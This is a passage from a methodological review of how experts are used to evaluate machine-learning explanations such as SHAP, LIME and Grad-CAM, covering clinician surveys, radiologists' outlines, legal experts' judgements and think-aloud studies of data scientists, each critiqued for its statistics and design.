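Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, used the simplest version of this design. They trained models on 8,464 hospital admissions in Taiwan to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. The best model was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Three paediatricians with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience scored the features on a five-point scale, and the researchers ranked the features by average score.

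| | Five most important features |
|---|---|
| SHAP, random forest | Lowest pulse, peak temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure, cardiovascular disease |
| Paediatricians | Immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease, cardiovascular disease |

The doctors' and the model's top-five lists share one feature, and their top-ten lists share three: cardiovascular disease, lowest systolic blood pressure and neuropsychological disease. The abstract reports this overlap for the random forest, but the results section reports it for a boosted tree model. Liu and colleagues conclude that doctors' reasoning could explain the model's list and that this "further validates" the approach. That conclusion is generous, because two random top-ten lists drawn from 40 features would share 2.5 on average.

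The low overlap doesn't show that the model is bad either. Diastolic blood pressure counts as a disagreement because it is missing from the paediatricians' top ten, although they included the closely related systolic pressure. Some of the mismatch may also come from comparing different kinds of importance. A doctor who rates immunodeficiency highly probably means that it is dangerous for a child who has it, whereas a global SHAP score averages over all children. Suppose a condition affects 1% of children and adds 30 points to their risk, with no interactions. The condition's SHAP value is 29.7 for those children and −0.3 for everyone else, which gives a mean absolute value of about 0.6. It would therefore rank below a feature that moves every child's estimate by one point.

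This may be why Rongali and colleagues found such different results for one patient and for the population. The average correlation with the physicians was 0.58 for the 12 features of a single patient. For the population ranking, the correlations were negative: −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results. Rongali and colleagues attribute this to severe but rare conditions. They take the single-patient result as strong support for the network's ranking, because the network's agreement with physicians was not significantly lower than the physicians' agreement with each other. But a test with only 12 features could easily miss a real difference, since a single correlation of 0.58 over that many features has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.87. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had an average correlation of 0.52.

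Rankings also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In the pneumonia data, the children who went to intensive care had a lower median peak temperature than the others (37.6 °C versus 38.4 °C). A paediatrician who rated temperature highly because high fever is dangerous would count as agreeing with the model, although the model had probably learned to associate lower temperatures with higher risk.

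Lundberg and colleagues ran a study that required no medical knowledge. They showed 34 online workers, not chosen for expertise, a small decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from fever and cough. The average risk was 20, a person with both symptoms had a risk of 80, and the workers divided the 60-point difference between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree checks first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as an older method by Saabas does. The result supports SHAP's way of sharing credit over the older one, but almost any fair rule would split the points equally here because the two symptoms have the same effect on the predicted risk.

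The older method did no worse than SHAP with professional fraud analysts. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied explanations of a model that flags fraudulent online purchases. Three analysts scored each feature of a transaction from 0 to 4 for each possible reason to call the transaction fraudulent or legitimate, such as a suspicious address. Each explanation showed six of the 112 features, and its alignment score was the average of the analysts' scores for those six. If a transaction had several reasons, the researchers used the one that gave the highest score.

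| Explanation method | Fraudulent (90% interval) | Legitimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter (Saabas's method) | 2.21 (2.09–2.37) | 1.28 (1.26–1.29) |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 (2.02–2.32) | 1.22 (1.20–1.23) |
| LIME | 2.05 (1.95–2.15) | 1.22 (1.21–1.23) |

For fraudulent transactions, all three intervals overlap. Lundberg and colleagues showed that TreeInterpreter lacks consistency, one of the three properties that SHAP values have, but the analysts' ratings did not reflect this. The scores for legitimate transactions are low largely because no choice of six features could score well. The analysts told the researchers that all features are about equally important when nothing looks fraudulent. It is also hard to say whether 2.15 out of 4 is good without knowing what six random features would score.

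The result of such a comparison also depends on which model the researchers explain. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) compares global SHAP rankings for a neural network and two boosted tree models trained on the same features. In one set of tests, the tree models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, but with the neural network's at 0.18 to 0.24. If two models' rankings correlate at 0.2, an expert's ranking that correlates at 0.9 with one can correlate at no more than about 0.6 with the other. So a panel's agreement with a tree ensemble is weak evidence that it would agree with a neural network trained on the same data.

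### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

For images, experts mark regions instead of ranking features. Radiologists outline the diseased area, and researchers compare the outline with the area that the saliency map highlights. The usual overlap score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A more lenient test, the hit rate, checks only whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

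A large test of this kind used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on 668 images, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The heatmaps came from convolutional networks (deep networks for images), and the best method for producing them was Grad-CAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer. On average, the heatmaps matched the outlines less well than the benchmark radiologists did on both measures, although they had better overlap scores for two conditions. They did worst on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. Low resolution is part of the problem, because a Grad-CAM heatmap may have only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Even the benchmark radiologists' highest average overlap for any condition was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

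*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better results. On 912 CT images, Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of tumours, and a hit rate of 0.91. CT scans and chest X-rays pose different problems, so the two results don't contradict each other. But it is surprising that such coarse heatmaps did as well on tumours as radiologists did on the X-ray condition where they scored best, and the result needs repeating.

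Clinicians can also rate finished heatmaps, which is quicker than drawing outlines. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a deep network for chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They found that 9% of the heatmaps highlighted visible image artefacts. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review left out cases in which a strange heatmap might have signalled an error.

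An outline is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because it marks where the disease is, and useful evidence can lie elsewhere. Radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall. A network that used this area would be relying on sensible evidence, even if that lowered its score.

### Four cases behind one score

The intensive-care example shows how an agreement score mixes up the quality of the model with the faithfulness of the explanation. Suppose the doctor ranks lactate first, followed by blood pressure, oxygen saturation, age and hour of admission. One model relies on the features in exactly this order. Another relies mainly on the hour of admission, a spurious clue, and then on the other features in the doctor's order.

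| Model relies most on | Explanation | Feature shown first | Correlation with doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Faithful | Lactate | 1.0 |
| Lactate | Unfaithful | Hour of admission | 0.0 |
| Hour of admission | Faithful | Hour of admission | 0.0 |
| Hour of admission | Unfaithful | Lactate | 1.0 |

A perfect agreement score can mean that the model and the explanation are both sound, or that a misleading explanation makes a bad model look good. A score of zero can mean that the explanation accurately shows a bad model's flaws, or that a faulty explanation makes a good model look bad, in which case a hospital might reject a model that works.

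The text classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" had a faithful explanation that looked absurd, while the discriminatory models built by Slack and colleagues had unfaithful explanations that looked fair. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* provides a milder example. It compares the top features from SHAP with those from Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes a neural network's output back through its layers. On one of two datasets, these two lists agreed less than any other pair. Yet each contained at least three of the predictors that experts had suggested, so the experts' suggestions gave little reason to prefer one list to the other.

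Researchers sometimes use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between experts' feature rankings and the model's. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FeatureSHAP, which divides a prompt or program into meaningful chunks and gives each chunk a Shapley-style share of the credit for a language model's output. They surveyed 37 people, of whom 26 were PhD or master's students and seven worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples of GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, writing or summarising code, with the influential chunks highlighted. The paper defines faithfulness as whether the attributions reflect each chunk's true influence on the output, and measures it by asking participants whether they agreed that the most intensely highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. The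 median answer was 4 out of 5.

The participants could not know how much each line had actually influenced the output, because they saw the input, the output and the highlights, but not what the model would have written without a given line. If the model had summarized a function well from its name alone, and FeatureSHAP had wrongly highlighted the main line of code, most developers would presumably have approved. The survey therefore measured plausibility, and a median of 4 is decent evidence that this group found the highlights plausible.

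Vitale and colleagues also ran a test relevant to faithfulness, inserting an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average share between 0.010 and 0.049, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. This is good evidence that FeatureSHAP can identify chunks that make no difference, but it doesn't show that FeatureSHAP ranks the remaining chunks correctly.

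A harder version of the test shows how easily plausible scores can be mistaken for faithful ones. The researchers inserted a chunk from another prompt in the same dataset and compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, a language model that guessed the scores from the prompt and output without testing how the explained model responded to anything. GPT-5-mini's average score for the irrelevant chunk was between 0.014 and 0.031, and FeatureSHAP's was between 0.009 and 0.035. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the margins were small. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini could identify the irrelevant chunk from its meaning alone. Its guesses would probably look sensible to developers as well.

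### Why disagreement is still useful

The best reason to ask experts is that their objections can uncover faults that accuracy tests miss. Rongali and colleagues' network gave high risk scores to patients prescribed a scopolamine patch. Doctors prescribe the patch to terminally ill patients to reduce fluid in the airways, so the prescription is a sign that they already expect the patient to die. A model that uses it would predict death very well on held-out data from the same hospital. It would be much less useful as an early warning, but only someone who knows what the patch is for would notice the problem.

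Rongali and colleagues found this by setting each feature to zero, running the network again and recording how far the predicted risk fell, rather than by using SHAP. The high score for the patch was therefore a measured change in the network's output, and the doctors used their knowledge to identify a fault in what the network had learned.

Sometimes accuracy cannot settle which model to use, and expert knowledge is the only other check. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 patients to predict ten-year survival for men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, a more advanced cancer stage never improves survival. A neural network and a boosted tree ensemble trained on the same data both violated this expectation, in different ways. The researchers then surveyed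 clinicians about which features should push survival in only one direction, and added their answers to the tree ensemble as constraints. The constrained model performed as well as the original, and clinicians would have good reason to prefer it because it matched their expectations.

Vallon and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment to test whether clinicians could spot the difference between the two models from explanations of single predictions. The difference was more apparent to clinicians when the models differed more in how they reached a patient's prediction. So experts can give useful feedback on attributions, but they are likely to miss subtle faults.

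Experts can also be wrong, and some attributions that surprise them reflect real patterns in the data. In the Taiwanese hospital's records, the children who needed intensive care did have lower peak temperatures, though a paediatrician might object that a lower temperature can't mean a sicker child. An objection is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the model, which developers can test without relying on the explanation. They can change the disputed feature for several patients and run the model again, or retrain it without that feature. If a doctor objects to the importance given to the hour of admission, and changing the hour doesn't alter any prediction, the explanation is wrong.

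## Experts' opinions of explanations in surveys and interviews

The most common way to involve experts is to show them explanations and ask what they think. For example, a team that built a medical model makes SHAP charts for a few patients, then asks a dozen doctors to rate the charts for clarity, trust and usefulness, or to discuss them in an interview. This takes each doctor an hour or less and doesn't affect any patient's care.

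Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 human-centered evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians about individual patients. Over 80% of the studies used methods that explain a model after training, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP appeared in 12 studies, and at least nine of those explained tree-based models, sometimes alongside other kinds. Most of the studies of deep networks involved medical images. Studies typically had fewer than 25 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more.

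The review classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These counts may overstate support, because the review reserved "negative" for explanations that clinicians saw as a barrier to reasonable practice. It classed a study by Rainey and colleagues as neutral, although the 12 radiographers preferred a plain yes-or-no answer to heatmaps. The distinction between positive and neutral is also unclear. Chanda and colleagues found that heatmaps raised dermatologists' confidence without significantly improving their diagnoses, which the review classed as positive. Matthiesen and colleagues found that LIME raised cardiologists' confidence without changing their decisions, which the review classed as neutral.

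### Trust compared with what?

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, ran a typical survey. Their system uses a boosted tree ensemble to detect abnormal heartbeats from 40 measurements of each beat. SHAP picks out the most influential measurements, and a language model turns them into a short written report. For one abnormal beat, the report attributed the decision mainly to a very wide QRS complex (the main spike of the heartbeat on an ECG) and an inverted T-wave. Twelve practising cardiologists read reports like this one and rated five statements:

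| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed (of 12) |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| The report increases trust | 11 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 |
| I would be comfortable using this as a diagnostic aid | 9 |

Nine of the 12 people would use the system, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 43% to 95%, so most cardiologists may not be comfortable with it. Even this interval assumes that the 12 were a random sample of cardiologists.

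The larger problem is that all 12 cardiologists saw the same reports, so the study can't show whether the reports increased trust more than the prediction alone would have, or more than a report the language model had written without SHAP. The second comparison matters because a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave are textbook signs of this kind of beat, so a language model could probably have written much the same report from the measurements alone. GPT-5-mini similarly produced sensible scores in the FeatureSHAP test without examining the explained model. The cardiologists' approval is therefore weak evidence about SHAP.

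More trust is not always good. Both reports reproduced in the paper explain correct predictions, made with 92% and 98% confidence, and a well-written report on a wrong prediction might have raised trust just as much. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not assess diagnostic impact. They nevertheless write in their introduction that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence", although the survey did not measure that confidence before and after participants saw the explanations.

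### Which method experts prefer

Some studies show each expert several explanations of the same prediction, so the ratings can at least be compared with each other. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about a planned early-warning system for heart failure. Each saw one patient's risk estimate with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and an Anchor. Counterfactuals are altered versions of the patient's values that would change the prediction. An Anchor is a short rule giving conditions under which the model makes this prediction.

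In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians rated two methods for explaining a boosted tree ensemble from ALFABETO, an Italian project that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. The methods were SHAP and AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around the patient's case. The clinicians also rated a second ALFABETO model, a Bayesian network, which represents how its variables depend on each other and is meant to need no added explanation.

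In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained BERT, a deep network for text, to find bug reports and similar notes in which developers admit to shortcuts in a program's architecture. They then asked ten senior software-engineering researchers to compare LIME and SHAP explanations of the model's predictions.

| Panel | Explained model | Preference |
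|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues, 15 cardiovascular professionals | Random forest | 12 ranked SHAP first |
| Bergomi and colleagues, 5 infectious-disease specialists | Boosted trees, Bayesian network | SHAP in 72% of choices |
| Bergomi and colleagues, 5 emergency doctors | Boosted trees, Bayesian network | SHAP in 44% of choices, AraucanaXAI in 36% |
| Sutoyo and colleagues, 10 software researchers | BERT (deep network) | 5 chose LIME, 4 SHAP, 1 neither |

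The doctors' preference for SHAP and the software experts' leaning towards LIME may partly reflect how the explanations were drawn. Haas and colleagues drew SHAP as coloured bars, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the Anchor as text. Sutoyo and colleagues drew LIME as a bar chart and SHAP as highlighted text with a probability scale. In both studies, the experts preferred the explanation drawn as bars. A fair comparison would draw both methods' scores in the same way, which is easy with LIME and SHAP because both give one number per feature.

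The software researchers' detailed ratings also suggest they were largely judging the display. On a five-point scale, they gave LIME 4.0 for accessibility and SHAP only 2.4, which is plausible. But they also rated LIME higher for fairness (3.8 against 3.2) and trustworthiness (3.4 against 3.1). The paper defines fairness and trustworthiness as qualities of the model, and both methods explained the same model. People who found LIME easier to read probably rated it higher on the other qualities too.

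Something similar may have happened in the ALFABETO study, where clinicians' ratings of how understandable an explanation was generally correlated with their ratings of how much it helped them decide. The correlation could also exist because an explanation doesn't help clinicians if they can't understand it.

Experts also tend to rate explanations higher when the format is familiar. One emergency doctor liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Haas and colleagues think SHAP did well partly because its bars resemble displays that clinicians already use. In a diabetes study by Kovalchuk and colleagues, summarised by Gambetti and colleagues, doctors found advice based on existing clinical policies easier to understand than machine-learning predictions with SHAP. A familiar format saves busy doctors time, but it does not affect whether the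 explanation is faithful to the model.

Experts also often disagree with each other. Bergomi and colleagues had two clinicians, one from each specialty, rate every case independently. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. No pair reached 0.4 for any method. With panels this small, the preferred method may depend on who volunteers. If one of the software researchers had chosen SHAP instead of LIME, SHAP would have been the most popular method in that group.

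### Liking a chart and understanding it

In the heart-failure interviews, 14 of the 15 professionals said the SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction. Seven of the 15 also made comments that Haas and colleagues classed as confusion or misunderstanding, for example about what the values meant. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said they did not know what a SHAP value was. After the interviewers explained the labels, most participants called the chart intuitive. The interviewers did not test whether participants could then read it correctly, for instance with a forward-simulation test.

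Some interview answers suggest that participants misjudged what SHAP explanations show. When asked what each explanation conveyed about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction, nine participants responded favourably about SHAP. But SHAP values add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong. A doctor can reasonably doubt a prediction when an absurd factor has the longest bar, but sensible factors are much weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because the model can weigh them badly.

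Four participants also thought the SHAP chart could help them choose a treatment. One cardiologist would use it to decide medication doses and look for problems such as anaemia. Looking for anaemia because haemoglobin has a long bar seems sensible, since a blood test can confirm or rule it out. Adjusting a dose is riskier, because the bar does not show how a drug would affect the patient.

Legal experts were more suspicious. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied how specialists in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, judged explanations of a random forest that rejects loan applicants. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. All nine saw a global SHAP plot, and eight also judged local SHAP plots for a rejected customer.

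Two of the experts said the local plots could be misleading. One expert had "a hunch" that the global plot was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a current account would not improve the customer's chances. The expert recognized, without using the mathematics, the danger of mistaking a SHAP value for the effect of changing a feature. The panel also strongly doubted that a customer could use local SHAP to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. This doubt was justified, because SHAP can make a discriminatory model look fair.

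The lawyers may have been more critical because they had a specific use in mind, which makes it easier to notice what a chart lacks. The researchers asked them to consider whether a customer could use the explanation to contest a rejection, while the 12 cardiologists only had to say whether a report was clear and increased their trust.

Clinicians in the ALFABETO study gave favourable ratings but also accepted most of the incorrect predictions. Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five incorrect ones, and on average they agreed with 86% of all ten. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the incorrect ones. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of overreliance, which is plausible, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it, because the clinicians made no decision before seeing the explanations and nobody saw the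 predictions without them. "Incorrect" also only means that the prediction differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and many of these cases may have been borderline.

### What experts ask for

Experts' requests are more informative than their scores. A heart-failure nurse wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges. Normal ranges would fill a gap, because SHAP compares a patient with the background data, whereas clinicians compare patients with healthy people. In intensive care, the average lactate may be abnormally high. A patient whose lactate is too high but below that average could get a bar pointing towards lower risk, which a doctor could misread as a sign that the lactate is normal.

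Clinicians also want to see trends. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that a steep rise often matters more than a single value. Another said that a risk of 83% means little on its own, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. Redesigning the chart could not have fully met this request, because the model used single laboratory results rather than changes over time.

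The third common request is for explanations that experts can act on. In another study that Gambetti and colleagues review, Bhattacharya and colleagues used SHAP with a logistic regression model for diabetes risk. Practitioners found SHAP informative but too complex, and preferred simple bar charts that compared the patient with others and came with suggested actions.

Counterfactuals seem to offer such suggestions, and several of the heart-failure professionals valued them for that reason, but others saw the danger. One suggestion in the table was to lower NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, which doctors can't influence directly. Another was to raise haemoglobin, and one cardiologist worried that somebody might give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Like a SHAP value, a counterfactual describes the model's prediction, not the effect of a treatment.

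Experts' wishes also conflict. Eight of the 15 heart-failure professionals wanted several explanations together, and one proposed showing SHAP first and the counterfactuals only after a click. In focus groups on a model for children's intensive care, clinicians preferred displays that took less effort, and how much they could absorb depended on their role (Barda et al.). Some of the lawyers wanted plain text instead of plots, while others wanted more information about the training data and the individual customer.

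Bienefeld and colleagues studied 112 clinicians and developers working with a tree-based model that forecasts a complication of brain haemorrhage. They found that the developers cared about how the model worked, while the clinicians cared about whether its output was clinically plausible. A team that refines its explanations until clinicians are satisfied may therefore make them more plausible without making them more faithful to the model. It could even make them less faithful, for example by hiding odd factors that influence the model's output.

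### When two explanations disagree

Different attribution methods often rank different features first for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with data scientists about this problem and measurements showing that popular methods often conflict. When explanations conflicted, the data scientists tended to choose between them using ad hoc rules of thumb. These participants were experts in machine learning, so doctors might find the conflict at least as troubling.

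In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The interviews used a prototype that alerts staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's early-warning alarm. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main factors behind the alert according to two explanation methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the other method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

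The clinicians were not very concerned about such discrepancies as long as the alert was accurate. This makes sense for someone who uses an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, because the examination will show what is wrong without a chart to explain it. The clinicians also thought explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once they have learned from experience whether it is useful.

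Rahman and colleagues deliberately used two correct alerts in their interviews, to find out whether clinicians would reject a good prediction because of a poor explanation. Their result is reassuring about that risk. But a clinician who receives an alert hours in advance doesn't know whether it is correct. An explanation would be most useful then, and two conflicting ones would be hardest to ignore. The interviews don't show whether conflicting explanations would help anyone notice a false alarm, or just let each doctor pick the explanation that fits what they already believe.

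It is also unclear which explanation was better. The study treats naming the vital sign that triggered the alarm as evidence that an explanation is correct. But the model made its prediction before the alarm and may have relied on something else. For example, a patient's rising breathing rate could have led it to predict an alarm that low blood pressure eventually set off. An explanation naming the breathing rate would then be faithful to the model, even though it would look wrong to anyone who knew what had triggered the alarm.

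### What small panels are good for

Researchers usually choose the examples that a panel sees, and they have good reasons to choose clear ones. Haas and colleagues had two experienced cardiologists check the patient case and all three explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. This avoided wasting participants' time on implausible material, but it also meant that 15 people judged SHAP from a single chart that experts had already approved. Unsurprisingly, ten of them said it matched their own clinical judgement. One of the two interviewers had also helped to develop the prototype, which may have made some participants more polite.

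Researchers could easily make such ratings more informative by drawing the cases at random, including some wrong predictions, and mixing in placebo explanations, such as bar charts with the scores shuffled between features. If doctors gave the real charts 4.2 out of 5 and the shuffled ones 4.0, the 4.2 would mean very little. Even then, the ratings would not show whether the charts improve decisions. In one study that Gambetti and colleagues review, higher explainability ratings were associated with worse clinician performance.

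Expert panels are much better at finding faults than at confirming merits. If 11 of 12 cardiologists approve of a report, they may just be polite or impressed by the prose, but if several people misread the same table, the table has a problem. Six of the 15 heart-failure professionals misread the three counterfactual scenarios as a time series, as though each row showed the patient's values at a later time. Clearer labels might prevent that. The interviews that revealed this took 27 to 43 minutes each, and no substantially new themes appeared after the thirteenth. A clinical trial using the same table would have cost far more, and the layout alone could have caused a disappointing result. Yet only 12 of the 31 studies in the review collected clinicians' feedback before developing the system.

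## How practitioners use SHAP when observed at work

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) asked 26 practitioners in health care and policy how they use feature attributions. All 26 said they concentrate on the five to eight features that drive a prediction most, and 21 said they also check the sign of some features. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether practitioners read the sign correctly or what they do when the top feature makes no sense.

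In its original form, contextual inquiry involves visiting people at their workplace, watching them do their own tasks and asking about the work as they do it. Researchers studying SHAP have used a looser version. They give participants a notebook (a document that combines code, charts and text) containing a dataset, a trained model and its explanations, and ask them to think aloud as they explore it. The tools are familiar and the problem is realistic, but the researchers choose the problem, so they can plant faults and see who notices them.

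### A dataset with planted faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists which problems come up in their daily work. They then built those problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company did the task, five with SHAP explanations of a boosted tree ensemble and six with an additive model and its own charts. Everyone received a printed tutorial, explored a notebook freely and answered ten questions, six of them about the built-in problems.

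| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994, and the question is whether the model would work today | 10 |
| The question asks for improvements based on explanations of only 20 errors | 8 |
| A tenth of high earners have their age replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Education appears twice, under two names | 3 |
| Weekly working hours are cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees appear under three different labels | 1 |

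The scoring was generous because any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests, counted as noticing a problem. The questions also hinted at the faults, for example by asking how age relates to income. Participants still noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average. The two problems that most people noticed required little chart reading, because anyone can doubt whether a model from 1994 still works. The other four were faults in the data, which participants noticed only 11 of the 44 times they could have.

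The age fault shows how practitioners can over-trust explanations. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, which here was 38. Because the researchers did this only for high earners, the models learned that 38-year-olds earn more, and the charts showed a spike at that age. The charts described the models accurately, and the spike was a clue to a problem in the data. One participant using the additive model saw it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the data, concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and reported the highest possible confidence. But the test used the same corrupted data as the model, so it was almost bound to give the same result.

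Some participants trusted the tools because other people use them. One said they did not fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. On average, the 11 participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Two participants instead lost faith in the tools. One, a SHAP user, decided that the display was easy to misinterpret, wanted to go back and check every answer, and asked whether reading a force plot required calipers. Kaur and colleagues classify this as under-use, though it seems one of the more sensible reactions in the study.

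### What 197 people made of the axes

Kaur and colleagues then put the same data, models and charts into an online survey. They advertised it within the company and on social media, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied answers. About half the participants saw the real charts. The others saw placebo explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

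Near the end, participants described in their own words what each chart's axes represented. The table shows how well they described the axis with the scores, with results for SHAP and the additive model combined.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Global chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
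| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The top row probably understates what people knew. The survey took about 44 minutes, and a tired participant who typed "SHAP value" may have understood more than that. Fatigue less easily explains the bottom row, where many participants misunderstood the whole chart because they thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

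Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts' content. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and they didn't rate the model as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants gave favourable deployment ratings. One participant who saw rearranged SHAP charts wrote that a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense".

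The deployment ratings are slightly less damning than they look because some participants judged the model by its accuracy, which was about 90% and didn't depend on the charts. Someone who relied on accuracy alone would have had no reason to rate the model differently when the charts were wrong. But anyone who believed the rearranged charts should have been worried by them.

Participants who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, with more confidence and less mental effort. This may be because the additive model's plots show directly how each feature changes the output, but the charts also looked different, so it is unclear whether the method or the chart design made the difference. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Confidence correlated at 0.49 with accuracy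 in reading the charts.

### Novices who beat experts

Experts did slightly worse than novices in a later study. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a boosted tree ensemble that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. "Expert" here means skilled in data science, and the task needed no specialist knowledge of the subject. After exploring a notebook, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and its explanations, with the charts still available. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. Their confidence was nearly the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

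Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to working style. The novices went through every plot, asked about colours and axis ranges, and returned to the plots before answering. The experts formed hypotheses about the data, examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many stopped consulting the plots once they felt they understood enough, and some preferred to write their own code. People who had read all the charts would naturally do better on a quiz about them.

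The timings only partly support this account. Novices spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial and experts 8.7%, a difference of about two minutes in a session of average length. But both groups spent almost the same share exploring the SHAP charts (31.6% for novices and 32.1% for experts).

There may also be no real difference between novices and experts. The 6.7-point gap is two-thirds of one question, and scores varied so much within each group that the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point lead for experts to a 21-point lead for novices. The expert and novice labels are also uncertain. Naqvi and colleagues set the boundary for experts at 67% on a test of AI knowledge, and say they overrode it only in rare cases, after interviewing the participant. Yet their appendix shows that seven of the 11 novices scored above 67% and one expert scored 45%. The median expert had held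 a relevant job for less than a year and a half. The study is much better evidence about how people read SHAP charts than about whether novices read them better than experts.

Naqvi and colleagues recruited these 23 people through university newsletters, professional channels and personal networks after discarding an earlier group. That group came from a call on Reddit and LinkedIn, which produced 400 responses with high scores on the knowledge test. In interviews, most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied, and the researchers found that they were using generative AI during the study. An online survey without interviews would probably have kept them, so surveys of this kind run today may be measuring AI output rather than participants' own understanding.

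### What watching people can establish

Watching people work shows how an error arises, which a quiz score can't. One of the novices remembered a SHAP plot as showing that men were more likely to survive the *Titanic*, then looked at the explanation for a single passenger and thought it fitted. Women survived at a much higher rate than men, so the novice had probably read the first plot backwards and then misread the second to match.

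Thinking aloud also reveals when people draw the wrong conclusion from something they have correctly noticed. Several experts saw outputs that looked biased because the model had fitted a few unusual cases too closely, and they took this as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model, and that SHAP had helped them find it. Another expert wondered whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It isn't, but others may have assumed an answer without mentioning it.

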